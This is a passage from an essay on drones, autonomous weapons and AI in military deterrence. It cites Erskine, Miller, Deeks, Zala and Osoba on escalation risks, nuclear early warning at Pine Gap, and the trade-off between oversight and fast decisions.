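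Drones would probably make a worse tripwire than soldiers. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that it might have killed 150 people and was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. A government that keeps its soldiers out of danger may therefore find it harder to convince an enemy that it will fight. On this point, the deterrence project comes closest to Baggiarini's earlier work on casualty aversion.

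Autonomous systems could also make a threat more convincing, because an enemy could not count on human leaders to hesitate. But they could start a war by accident. Erskine and Miller give the example of autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles interacting in unexpected ways and escalating a conflict. Deeks adds that an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's.

Benjamin Zala of Monash University, who also contributed to Erskine's project, thinks AI could make a country more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which would help stabilise deterrence. But Zala warns against relying too much on AI for early warning of an attack, including in the systems of non-nuclear allies. This matters for Australia, which hosts part of the American missile-warning network at Pine Gap.

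Osonde Osoba, another contributor, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient checks on military AI weaken deterrence by slowing a government's decisions. The political transparency that Baggiarini wants could cause the same problem, because public scrutiny takes time and a deterrent threat may depend on a fast response.
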